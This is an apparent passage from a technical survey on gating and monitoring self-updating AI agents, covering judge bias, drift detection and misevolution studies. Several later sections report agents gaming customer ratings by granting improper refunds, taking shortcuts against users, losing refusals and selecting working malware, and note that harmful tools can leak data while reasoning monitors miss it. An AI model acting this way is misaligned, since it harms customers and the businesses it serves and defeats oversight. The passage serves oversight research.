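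Judges can also favour models related to themselves. This bias is hard to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's replies simply for being better. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how much different judges supported the same replies, checking, for example, whether a Qwen judge supported Qwen's replies more than Llama, Gemma and Yi judges did. Each family's judge gave its own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found a less uniform pattern among older models. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, weaker Claude models hardly did, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

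If the incumbent and the candidate use the same underlying model, much of this preference should cancel out. It matters more if an update switches to a model from the judge's family. Awuni and colleagues also found that judges tended to favor text that was easier for them to predict. This tendency statistically accounted for 61% of the family effect, though the analysis doesn't establish a cause. If familiarity does influence judges, a loop that keeps whatever they prefer could gradually make the assistant write like its judge without serving customers any better.

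### Several judges, few independent opinions

Adding judges seems an obvious remedy, but it works only if they make different mistakes. The correction for paraphrased probes applies here too. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the number of independent judges they are worth is about

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using examples that 100 people had labelled. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree,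 so these error rates are probably higher than they would be on clear-cut cases.

Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier models from different companies on RewardBench and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data, the correlation was 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent ones. That panel still beat every individual judge, so correlated panels can be useful.

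Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The added judges' different mistakes are useful only if those judges aren't too inaccurate. On RewardBench, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. On the safety set, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

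In a self-modifying system, the judge's errors also need to differ from the system's. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that store past attempts with a grade and reuse the highly graded ones. When the agent graded itself, it gave some wrong answers high grades and reused them as examples for later answers. Stronger graders, including ones from other model families, were more accurate overall, but they still tended to make errors on the same memories that the agent had overrated. Asadolahi and colleagues therefore recommend a different kind of evidence, such as running a program or looking up a fact. For the shop, the order database can confirm whether a postcode matches without a judging model.

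### When a second evaluator is worth having

Cheng and colleagues give a formula for whether a gate improves a system on average. Let π be the share of proposals that are good, α the gate's acceptance rate for them and G their average gain. The other proposals are bad, with a false-acceptance rate of β and an average loss of L. The expected change per proposal is

παG − (1 − π)βL.

Suppose that 10% of the assistant's proposals are good, and that an evaluator accepts 60% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. A good change gains 1 point and a bad one loses 2. The expected change is

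0.1 × 0.6 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.06 − 0.09 = −0.03.

The evaluator rejects 95% of bad proposals and the assistant still gets worse, because there are nine bad proposals for every good one.

The gate could also require a second, equally accurate evaluator to agree. If their errors are independent, both accept 36% of the good proposals (0.6²) and 0.25% of the bad ones (0.05²). The expected change becomes 0.036 − 0.0045, or about +0.03. If both evaluators always reach the same verdict, the expected change is still −0.03.

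Real evaluators fall in between. If two evaluators each accept with probability p and their decisions have a correlation of ρ, both accept with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Applying this separately to the good and bad proposals gives:

| Evaluators | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 60% | 5% | −0.03 |
| Two, independent | 36% | 0.25% | +0.03 |
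| Two, correlation 0.21 | 41% | 1.2% | +0.02 |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 49% | 2.9% | −0.003 |
| Two, identical verdicts | 60% | 5% | −0.03 |

The table uses two averages that Hossain and colleagues measured, 0.21 for ten judges built on small open models and 0.56 for the three frontier models. They measured errors in choosing between replies, not in accepting updates, so the table is only an illustration. It still suggests that using two leading models as judges could leave the assistant no better off than if it had never changed.

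A second evaluator also blocks good changes. If half of the proposals were good, one evaluator would give +0.25 and two independent ones about +0.18. With these acceptance rates, gains and losses, the second evaluator helps only when fewer than about 28% of proposals are good. A larger loss raises that limit, so a second check is easier to justify when a bad change could send refunds to strangers than when it could only produce clumsy wording.

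Improving the first evaluator may be a better use of effort. Cutting its false acceptances from 5% to 2% would give about +0.02 without blocking any more good changes. Cheng and colleagues found something similar with program tests. Across 479 comparisons, the tests visible to the agent wrongly favoured 209 proposals, while a score based on private tests and checks of relationships between outputs wrongly favoured 12. Their errors were only weakly correlated (0.164), yet also requiring the visible tests to pass changed none of the decisions, because those tests caught nothing that the better score had missed.

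Letting the agent judge itself allowed more harmful updates but did not lower the average score. In the eight-run comparison, a gate that relied on the agent's own estimate of correctness accepted an average of 3.38 updates per run, of which 1.75 lowered the hidden score. The gate based on program tests accepted 0.75 harmful updates per run, but its agent's average score was 0.713, compared with 0.736 for the self-judging gate. The error ranges of the two averages overlap, and both averages are below the 0.775 scored by the copy that never learned.

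### Has the assistant changed, or the judge?

Suppose the judge flags 3% of the assistant's replies one week and 8% the next. The assistant may have got worse, or it may have stayed the same while the company that runs the judging model updated that model.

An anchor set can separate these explanations. It is a fixed set of replies that people have labelled and the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Because the replies and labels don't change, a lasting shift in the anchor scores must come from the judge. If the judge scores the anchors as before but flags more live replies, the cause is probably a change in the assistant or in what customers are asking.

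Li makes this comparison with a bet like the one in PACE. If y is the judge's score for an anchor and h is the human label, both between 0 and 1, the method tracks

g = (y − h + 1)/2

and compares it with the average g at the start. One bet gains if the judge becomes harsher and another if it becomes more lenient. With a single scoring question and a 5% limit on false alarms, either bet must reach 40. A separate bet watches the live scores. If only the live scores raise an alarm, Li's rule attributes it to the system. If the anchors also raise one, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards, the rule attributes the change to the judge.

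Li tested this rule on two real changes of judge. It detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the assistant. With a stricter scoring prompt, which also distorted the live scores, it correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, raised alarms in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. The anchors need frequent rescoring, because if they react too slowly, the rule will attribute the judge's change to the assistant. When both alarms go off together, the rule attributes the change to the judge even if the assistant has also got worse, so the operator still has to recheck the recent replies.

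Knowing that the judge has changed doesn't settle what to do about it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced judges with newer versions from the same families and had them score proposals for machine-learning research. They distinguish three results:

- If every score moves by a similar amount but the order stays the same, the operator can adjust the pass mark.
- If the order changes, no adjustment of old scores will recover the new ones, so the new judge must score the items again.
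- If the judge stops distinguishing good from bad, the operator shouldn't use it.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, even though its written explanations remained specific to each one. Anyone who read only the explanations might not have noticed.

Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 calls on anchor items are enough to tell these cases apart. But anchors chosen to be clearly good or clearly flawed can exaggerate a shift. A new Gemma judge looked stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference that could have been due to chance.

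The anchor set can also correct the judge's counts. Suppose staff have labelled 100 wrongful refunds and 100 proper replies, and the judge flags 80 of the former and 5 of the latter. If it flags 8% of live replies, the true rate of wrongful refunds, r, satisfies

0.80r + 0.05(1 − r) = 0.08,

so r is 4%, half the rate that the judge reported. Three in five of its flags are false alarms, and it misses one wrongful refund in five. This correction assumes that the judge makes errors on live replies at the same rates as on the anchors, so the anchors should resemble current traffic. They also need new labels whenever the shop changes its policy. Otherwise, a judge that correctly applies the new 14-day returns period will appear to have drifted.

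## How is slow drift detected across many accepted updates?

The small losses a gate allows can add up. If the online shop's gate accepts any candidate that scores no more than half a point below the incumbent, 40 accepted updates could cut the pass rate from 90% to 70%. On 300 probes, half a point is one or two probes, which is within the chance error of a single comparison. But after 40 such updates, the assistant would fail 60 more probes than the original version, and comparing those two versions directly would make the decline obvious.

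### Bio-creep

The term "bio-creep" comes from drug trials. A company can win approval for a new drug with a non-inferiority test against an existing one. If each new drug becomes the standard for the next trial, the standard can gradually fall. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated the same process for medical software, which a company can change far more quickly than a drug.

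The simulated software sorts patients into ill and healthy. It is scored on sensitivity, the share of ill people it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update is acceptable if neither score falls more than 5 points below the reference and at least one score rises. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next did the reverse. Each was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two consecutive updates lowered both scores by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better.

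The final sensitivity, averaged over 50 repetitions, depended heavily on the reference:

| Approval policy | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing only with the first version prevented bio-creep in the first simulation but worked poorly in the second. Once the software had improved, a new version could lose much of that gain and still beat the weak original. Only the last policy did well in both simulations.

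That policy tests a candidate against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. Because the candidate must pass every test, adding references doesn't raise the chance of accepting a bad one. An error budget also limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 rounds to 0.2. However, the policy slows progress. In another simulation, where every proposal was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under this policy, compared with 77.1% under the one that used only the latest version. Feng and colleagues concede that this policy and a more lenient variant can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years.

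The shop should therefore compare each candidate with at least two versions, the incumbent and a reference snapshot. It could add every other accepted version with almost no extra work by storing their results on the fixed probes. But because of the winner's curse, a gate that required candidates to match the best of 40 stored scores would reject some good ones. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by testing on newly collected patient data. The shop should also keep its first snapshot when it approves a newer one. If it replaced the snapshot every month and tolerated a one-point loss each time, it could lose 12 points in a year.

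### Adding up small deviations

Even with a good reference, the gate may judge each check separately and ignore a series of slightly bad results. The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up. Let x_t be the number of failures at check t, μ the number expected if nothing has changed, and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total starts at zero and follows

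S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k).

The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a chosen level h. Because S_t can't go below zero, a long run of good results can't lower it so far that a later decline is missed.

Suppose the shop runs 1,000 probes at each check and expects 20 failures. It sets the allowance at 5 and the alarm level at 15. While the count stays around 20, each check subtracts about 5, so the total stays near zero. If an update causes a lasting rise to 30 failures, each check adds 30 − 20 − 5 = 5 on average. The total reaches 5, 10, 15 and then 20, so the alarm sounds at the fourth check.

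CUSUM also works for gradual drift. If each accepted update adds half a failure, the total stays at zero until the tenth check, when the count reaches 25. It passes 15 at the eighteenth check, when the count is 29. The assistant has then lost only 0.9 points, and no single update has cost it more than 0.05. (These are average figures, and chance would move the alarm a little earlier or later.)

A lower alarm level detects drift sooner but causes more false alarms. With a fresh random sample of 1,000 requests at each check, a level of 15 gives roughly one false alarm in several thousand checks. A level of 5 would detect the rise to 30 failures at the second check instead of the fourth, but with nightly checks it would cause a false alarm every month or two. The allowance determines how small a change the detector can find. If failures rise to an average of 24 and stay there, a typical check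 subtracts one from the total, so the rise could go unnoticed for a long time. A common choice for the allowance is half the smallest rise worth detecting.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, a 2026 paper on detecting when a model starts making things up, explains why CUSUM is so widely used. For a given rate of false alarms, no detector can respond faster than a certain limit, and CUSUM approaches that limit as false alarms become very rare. But this holds only if CUSUM uses the right statistical description of the data. In the paper, a CUSUM with a poorly fitting description took 41 tokens to respond, when the theoretical limit was 1.3.

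CUSUM settings chosen for one model may not suit another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) set a CUSUM's alarm level using conversations with GPT-4o-mini, where it gave no false alarms in 12 conversations of unchanging difficulty. With Llama-3 70B, the same settings gave three false alarms in 12. Even the GPT-4o-mini result is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 22%.

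### Why the same probes are not fresh samples

The shop's false-alarm figures assume new requests at every check. If it reruns the same 1,000 probes, the failure count usually varies less. Suppose 980 probes always pass and 20 always fail. The count is then 20 every night, and even one extra failure means something has changed. If 40 probes each fail half the time instead, the average is still 20, but the count typically varies by about three from night to night. The formula for random samples would give a variation of about 4.4 in both cases.

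The operator can measure the real variation by running the unchanged snapshot many times. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison between two samples from the same model a null test, because the true difference is zero. In a test of self-interested behaviour, 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for two of them, the number expected by chance.

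A null test measures noise on the chosen probes but doesn't make them more representative. After 300 nights, the shop has 300 measurements of the same 1,000 situations, not a sample of 300,000 requests. *RADE*, a 2026 framework for managing safe language-model systems, recommends testing each update on both a lasting regression set and a fresh set that reflects changing requests. The shop could run one CUSUM on fixed probes that the gate doesn't use in its decisions and another on a new random sample of labelled requests.

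### What to track

Pass rates are the easiest results to interpret, but a combined pass rate can hide drift in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not move, although self-interest and acceptance of human oversight both shifted clearly. He then wrote new questions for those two. He defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that almost always gave the good answer and 6.5 to 11 points for less consistent models. Halving these figures takes four times as many questions.

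An operator without the correct answers might track whether a model's repeated replies agree with each other, but agreement can rise while accuracy falls. In Şenol's 100-turn conversations about budgets, stock and similar records, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20, while the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This decline happened within conversations, not across updates, but an assistant that relies on its own mistaken notes could go wrong in the same way.

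The operator can also use a two-sample test to check whether two versions' outputs differ, without deciding which are correct. The test measures the distance between the two sets of outputs, then shuffles the version labels many times to find how large a distance chance alone would produce. Suppose last month's assistant and today's each issue 300 refunds for the same 1,000 requests. A test that compares those shares finds no change, even if today's version refuses 40 of the earlier refunds and approves 40 others. *RADE* instead measures D, the share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes, which is 8% here. D is like Usama and Qadir's leakage, but it covers all requests, not only those outside a declared region.

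*RADE* compares consecutive versions. If 40 updates each change 1% of decisions, the total change could be from zero to 40%, depending on whether later updates reverse earlier ones or add to them. The shop should therefore also calculate D against the snapshot. The new decisions may be better, so a high D only identifies requests to inspect. D can also stay low when the content of the replies changes but the type of decision doesn't.

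Two-sample tests can also reveal that a supplier has changed a rented model without announcing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) takes the number of queries into account because this monitoring has to run repeatedly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, and reports 37 suspected changes across 29 access points from seven providers. It flagged a change only when there was a jump of at least 12 standard deviations above the running average, but nobody outside the providers could confirm what had happened. The paper also can't show whether a change made a model less safe.

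Researchers with access to a model's weights can also look for drift in its internal activations. Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in those activations that separate replies showing a trait, such as flattery, from replies that don't. A simple way to find one is to subtract the average activation for one group of replies from the average for the other. Researchers then measure how far each new version has moved in that direction. Kaplan reports that a later monitor, by Nghiem and colleagues, separated harmful from harmless fine-tuning almost perfectly, including on types of training data it hadn't been built with. It detected significant drift at about the same point in training as the model's replies became measurably worse, so it gave no early warning.

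Kaplan used that monitor's code alongside his own questions. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful answers gave 1.2 points fewer good answers to the self-interest questions than one trained on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning off, it gave 30.4 points fewer, so a monitor should test every reasoning setting the operator might use. The activations also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, but Kaplan took those readings with reasoning off too, so the experiment doesn't show that activations reveal drift that no behavioural test could find.

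| What to track | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Probes with reliable scoring | Behaviour outside the suite; a lost safeguard while another still blocks the harm |
| Output distributions | Outputs from both versions, but no correct answers | Whether a change is good or bad; anything the chosen measure ignores |
| Internal activations | Access to the running model's internals | Traits for which nobody has found a direction |

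### Did the assistant change, or did its customers?

Live results can get worse while the assistant stays the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on monitoring, lists changes in users, prompts, searchable documents and the model itself as separate reasons for an alarm. An anchor set can rule out a change in the judge. To separate the assistant from its customers, the shop can run the old and current versions on both old and recent requests. Suppose it finds these rates of wrongful refunds:

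| | January snapshot | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| January's requests | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| June's requests | 4.0% | 5.5% |

The rate customers experienced rose from 2% to 5.5%. The snapshot's rate rose by 2 points, so harder requests account for that part of the increase and the updates account for the remaining 1.5 points. A fixed suite built from January's requests would have shown a rise of only half a point, because the updates mostly hurt performance on requests that have become more common since then.

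This comparison can't show why the customers changed. They may be asking for more doubtful refunds because they have learned that the assistant grants them. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, makes a similar point about medical software, which may change doctors' decisions as they learn to trust or distrust it.

A changing population also weakens the protection against bio-creep. In one of the 2019 simulations, the ranking of the versions kept changing, and bad updates looked better at certain moments. The policy that compared candidates with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating. Feng therefore proposes a system that learns from results how readily to approve updates. The system may also decline to make a prediction, which incurs a fixed penalty. If conditions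 don't change too abruptly, its average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin. At the shop, declining would mean passing the customer to a member of staff.

### Combined drift scores

Some researchers put several signals into a single number. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, calculate a Goal Drift Index that compares a system's replies with those of its initial version:

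GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution.

The meaning part measures the distance between numerical representations of the replies, and the vocabulary part measures the difference in word frequencies. The format part covers features such as length and the use of lists. The distribution part measures how far the whole set of recent replies has moved from the original set. The researchers chose the weights and an alarm level of 0.44 to match people's judgements of which replies had drifted.

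The researchers tested the index on Qwen3-8B, which revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 rounds, using feedback on each attempt. The average quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 for programming, from 0.689 to 0.805 for mathematics and from 0.678 to 0.704 for truthfulness. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. The system broke none of the researchers' rules in programming or mathematics. In the truthfulness tasks it broke them 170 times, including 91 cases of making things up, but the average index for those tasks stayed below its alarm level.

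The formula makes this kind of miss likely because it measures how much a reply changes, which is a poor guide to how harmful the change is. If the shop's assistant turned its returns policy into a long bulleted list, the format part could reach 1, and with the other parts at 0.2, the index would be about 0.37. Changing "cannot" to "can" in a refund decision would reverse the decision but barely move the index.

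Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the results can't show that the index prevented any harm. The paper also contradicts itself, giving the number of calibration tasks as both 6 and 18, and the share of tasks that settled on a stable answer as both 27.5% and 91.5%.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more alarming figures for groups of agents working together. Task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and human interventions roughly triple. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows that Rath designed to imitate agents built on GPT-4 and Claude models, although the paper's limitations section refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months. Part of the result is also circular, because Rath classifies a system as drifted when a 12-part stability index is low, and one of the parts is the rate of human intervention. The index may still be a useful list of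 things to record, such as the order in which agents use tools, but the figures shouldn't serve as estimates of how often real agents drift.

### Forecasting where a system will go

So far, the shop has had one shared assistant to test. If the assistant instead kept separate notes on each of 10,000 customers, testing every version after every change would be infeasible, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out.

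There would also be too little data on each version. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a simple threshold test can reliably detect from n answers. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it is

δ = (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √n,

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result before and after the drop. Starting from 80% accuracy, 20 answers can reveal a drop of about 24 points, and it takes 360 to reveal one of 5 points. Checking repeatedly raises both figures. Pooling customers would provide more answers, but it could hide a severe fault in one customer's version.

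Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want evaluators to study how systems develop. Evaluators would map the kinds of behaviour a system can reach, estimate how likely each is, and forecast where a particular copy is heading. They would do this in a sandbox where many copies learn from long series of simulated interactions, pausing learning at regular intervals to test each copy. The results can train a monitor that predicts a copy's later behaviour from its current state and next interactions, and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction.

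The shop could simulate 200 customers and test each copy ten times with its 300 probes. That would take 600,000 probe runs in total, compared with three million a night for testing every real customer's version. But if none of the 200 copies went wrong, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, or 150 of the 10,000 customers. That bound also assumes that the simulated customers behave like real ones.

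More simulation may not remove two obstacles to forecasting. The first is sensitivity to small differences, as in weather forecasting. If the gap between two nearly identical copies doubles every ten sessions, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends a reliable forecast by only about 33 sessions. The second is that a system may have several stable patterns of behaviour, called attractors in mathematics. An assistant that once notes "this customer likes quick refunds" may keep retrieving that note and writing more like it. If no simulated customer triggers the first note, the sandbox will never reveal the pattern. One example can prove that either problem exists, but no number of clean simulations can rule it out. An attacker can also search for inputs that cause either problem.

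No one yet knows how serious these obstacles are in practice. The paper argues a position and doesn't test a working monitor. The one existing forecaster it describes predicts how a model's behaviour changes within a single context, which is easier than predicting the effect of months of stored notes. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's systems and designing new ones to be easier to forecast. For example, a developer could choose update rules that bring slightly different copies closer together, or stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts of its behaviour are reliable. If the shop could predict its assistant's behaviour for only 50 sessions, it could clear each customer's notes after 50, but the assistant would then forget useful preferences as well as harmful ones.

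## What happens to self-updating systems with and without a gate?

Researchers have already let agents update themselves and measured the results, whereas forecasting is still mostly a proposal. They have mostly measured safety in loops without a safety gate and task success in loops with one, so there is good evidence that ungated updates can cause harm, but much less evidence of how much of that harm a gate prevents.

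### Four routes to a less safe agent

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve through their own experience. They call it "misevolution" when this process causes unintended harm. They tested four parts of an agent that can change, with each change taking effect without a safety check.

| What changes | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Absolute-Zero and AgentGen, which train on tasks they generate; SEAgent, which operates a computer | Safety scores fell for every Absolute-Zero and AgentGen model, and in most risk categories for SEAgent |
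| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%; the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6% |
| Tools | Agents built on eight models, with 25 pairs of tasks | The second task ended unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and in 76.0% with GPT-4o, the worst model |
| Workflow | AFlow, which rearranges the steps an agent follows, with Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%; the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1% |

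Shao and colleagues updated the weights of two Absolute-Zero models over 200 training steps and tested them every ten steps. Safety fell steadily, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Because each step changed little, a gate would need to compare the model with a frozen early version. The decline was easier to see in SEAgent, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training but no longer did either afterwards.

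SE-Agent's weights never changed. It spent three rounds repairing software and writing down strategies that had worked, then answered requests for harmful code with those notes in its context. The baseline was the same agent without notes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the notes' content from the effect of adding any long text about coding. Whatever the cause, even a small set of refusal probes would almost certainly have detected the harm, because an agent that refuses 54.4% of harmful requests has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of refusing 20 in a row (0.544²⁰).

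In another memory experiment, which closely resembles the online shop, an agent handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and stored its past exchanges along with the customers' feedback. The researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. This is one simulation with few test queries, but it shows why a gate should test each change to the notes rather than wait for a monthly review.

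Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 histories by hand, in which a shortcut had usually earned good feedback. Given these histories, seven leading models took the shortcut against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. They never did so without the histories. One medical agent told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. The results show that a skewed memory can cause this behavior, but not how often such memories develop, because the histories were handwritten.

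AFlow had a gate of sorts, because its search kept the workflow that scored best on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow prompted the model for three separate solutions and then tended to select the most detailed one. When the request was for malware, the workflow selected a program with working communication to an attacker's server over one that only printed messages.

Such a step could greatly reduce refusals. The original workflow refused 36.3% of harmful requests. If three attempts refused independently, all three would refuse 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% observed. Real attempts at the same request tend to agree, so this calculation doesn't fully explain the drop. But it shows that an agent can become much less safe without any change to its underlying model.

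The tool results are weaker evidence about self-modification. In each pair of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking a file, and then reuse it where the file might contain a trap. These tests included no comparison with an agent that wrote fresh code for the second task, which might have been just as careless. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in software projects from the internet, and the best model refused to turn these projects into tools only 7.28% of the time. An instruction to assess safety first raised that rate to 69.0%.

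The other remedies helped less. Telling SE-Agent to treat its notes as reference material raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one Absolute-Zero model raised its share of safe replies from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. Shao and colleagues also proposed scanning new tools for vulnerabilities before an agent can store them. This would be a gate, but they did not test it.

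### Separating the update from bad luck

Because an agent's results vary from run to run, a later failure doesn't prove that an update caused it. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, address this by pairing each self-modifying agent with a copy that can't modify itself. Both act as personal assistants to a fictional user whose emails, calendar, finances and health records fill 89 files. The test has four steps:

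1. The agent does five everyday tasks and receives feedback. It may rewrite one part of itself: its instructions, its memory procedures or its tools.
2. The researchers switch off further updates.
3. The updated agent and the unchanged copy each attempt five new tasks, all of which have a safe solution.
4. A failure counts against self-modification only if the unchanged copy behaved safely and a judging model gives the link to a saved update at least 4 out of 5.

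The everyday tasks reward habits that help in one setting and do harm in another, though none of the tasks contains a request to break a rule. At the shop, the assistant might learn to attach a customer's full history to every message because this helps the returns team, and later send the same history to a courier. In one case in the study, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

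Across 720 tests with three models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and the unchanged copies 35.7%. The updated agents also broke a safety rule in 43.9% of the tests, while the unchanged copies never did. The unchanged copies had no violations largely because Das and colleagues used an automated search to choose the tests. The search revised each task up to five times, looking for a version on which only the updated agent failed.

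The full set of task versions gives a fairer comparison. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), and the unchanged copies failed 833 (24.3%). In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the unchanged copy did. If updates never made an agent safer, those 242 failures were due to chance, and a similar number of the 514 probably were too. That would leave about 270 failures, or 8% of attempts, attributable to self-modification.

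Even 8% may be too high, because these versions came from a search for tasks that only the updated agent would fail. The study's very small p-values were also calculated as if several versions of one task were independent. The evidence supports the claim that ordinary updates can cause safety failures, but the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in normal use.

In the selected tests, failure rates were higher for changes to tools (55.8%) than for changes to instructions (38.8%) or memory (37.1%). Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before its output takes effect. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs from Kimi K2.5 and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about nine in ten harmful outputs caused by faulty instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those caused by a faulty tool, because the reasoning can look harmless while the tool leaks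 data. Tools therefore need separate tests before the agent can use them.

Comparing these two agents can trace a failure only to the whole series of updates. To trace it to one update, the agents would have to differ only in that update, which is the comparison a gate makes when it tests one candidate at a time.

### A gate that replays earlier sessions

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* describes an agent that writes itself a new rule when its scores stall or fall. The rule takes effect provisionally before the gate determines whether to keep it. The gate replays up to three earlier sessions with the same kind of failure and up to two in which something had worked. It keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any session.

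The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Replays settled 803 of the decisions and led to 383 rejections. In 211 of those rejections, the rule had fixed the original failure but made something else worse, so a gate that checked only for the fix would have accepted it.

Some of the 211 rejected rules may have been harmless and failed by chance. The gate checks four scores in each of five sessions, which gives it 20 chances to find a drop. If these comparisons were independent and each had a 5% chance of showing a false drop, the gate would reject a harmless rule 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Nobody repeated the replays to see how often the verdicts would change. The gate probably also accepted some harmful rules, because two protected sessions can reveal only a small part of the damage a rule might do.

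The study compared agents with and without this system in 16 matched pairs, using four models on four sets of tasks. The score was higher with the system in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the gain excludes zero in only two. One of the two is GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, where agents carry out long tasks across simulated apps. Its average task score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, with a 95% interval of 0.006 to 0.040 for the gain.

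These gains can't be credited to the gate, because the agents in the comparison group wrote no rules. The difference combines the effects of scoring every turn, writing rules and filtering them. The paper's main stated limitation is that it has no comparison with agents that write the same rules and keep them without a test. The nearest substitute is Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Replay wasn't possible there, so the gate only checked whether the failure became rarer over the next three sessions, and it rejected nothing. Scores rose there as well, but with ten tasks per model the results are too uncertain to show whether the stricter gate mattered.

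Approving each rule separately also failed to keep the rules working well as a set. With GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, the system's advantage fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the agent to use well. This happened in one of five configurations with detailed records, and chance alone would produce a decline that clear in at least one of five about a tenth of the time.

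A second check, which replayed stored cases with all the active rules in force, didn't prevent the decline. It only detects drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, and this loss was small and spread over many tasks. The system also cost 1.72 times as much in total as the ordinary agents, and its runs took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

The study provides evidence that the system as a whole modestly improved task success. It doesn't show that the gate made the agents safer, because none of the scores measured safety.

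### Testing skills before the agent can read them

Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, did run the ungated version. Their agent solves command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and writes down skills, which are short pieces of advice for later tasks. One version keeps every skill. In the other, a new skill goes into a store that the agent can't see, and it has to pass several checks to get out:

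- A program checks its format.
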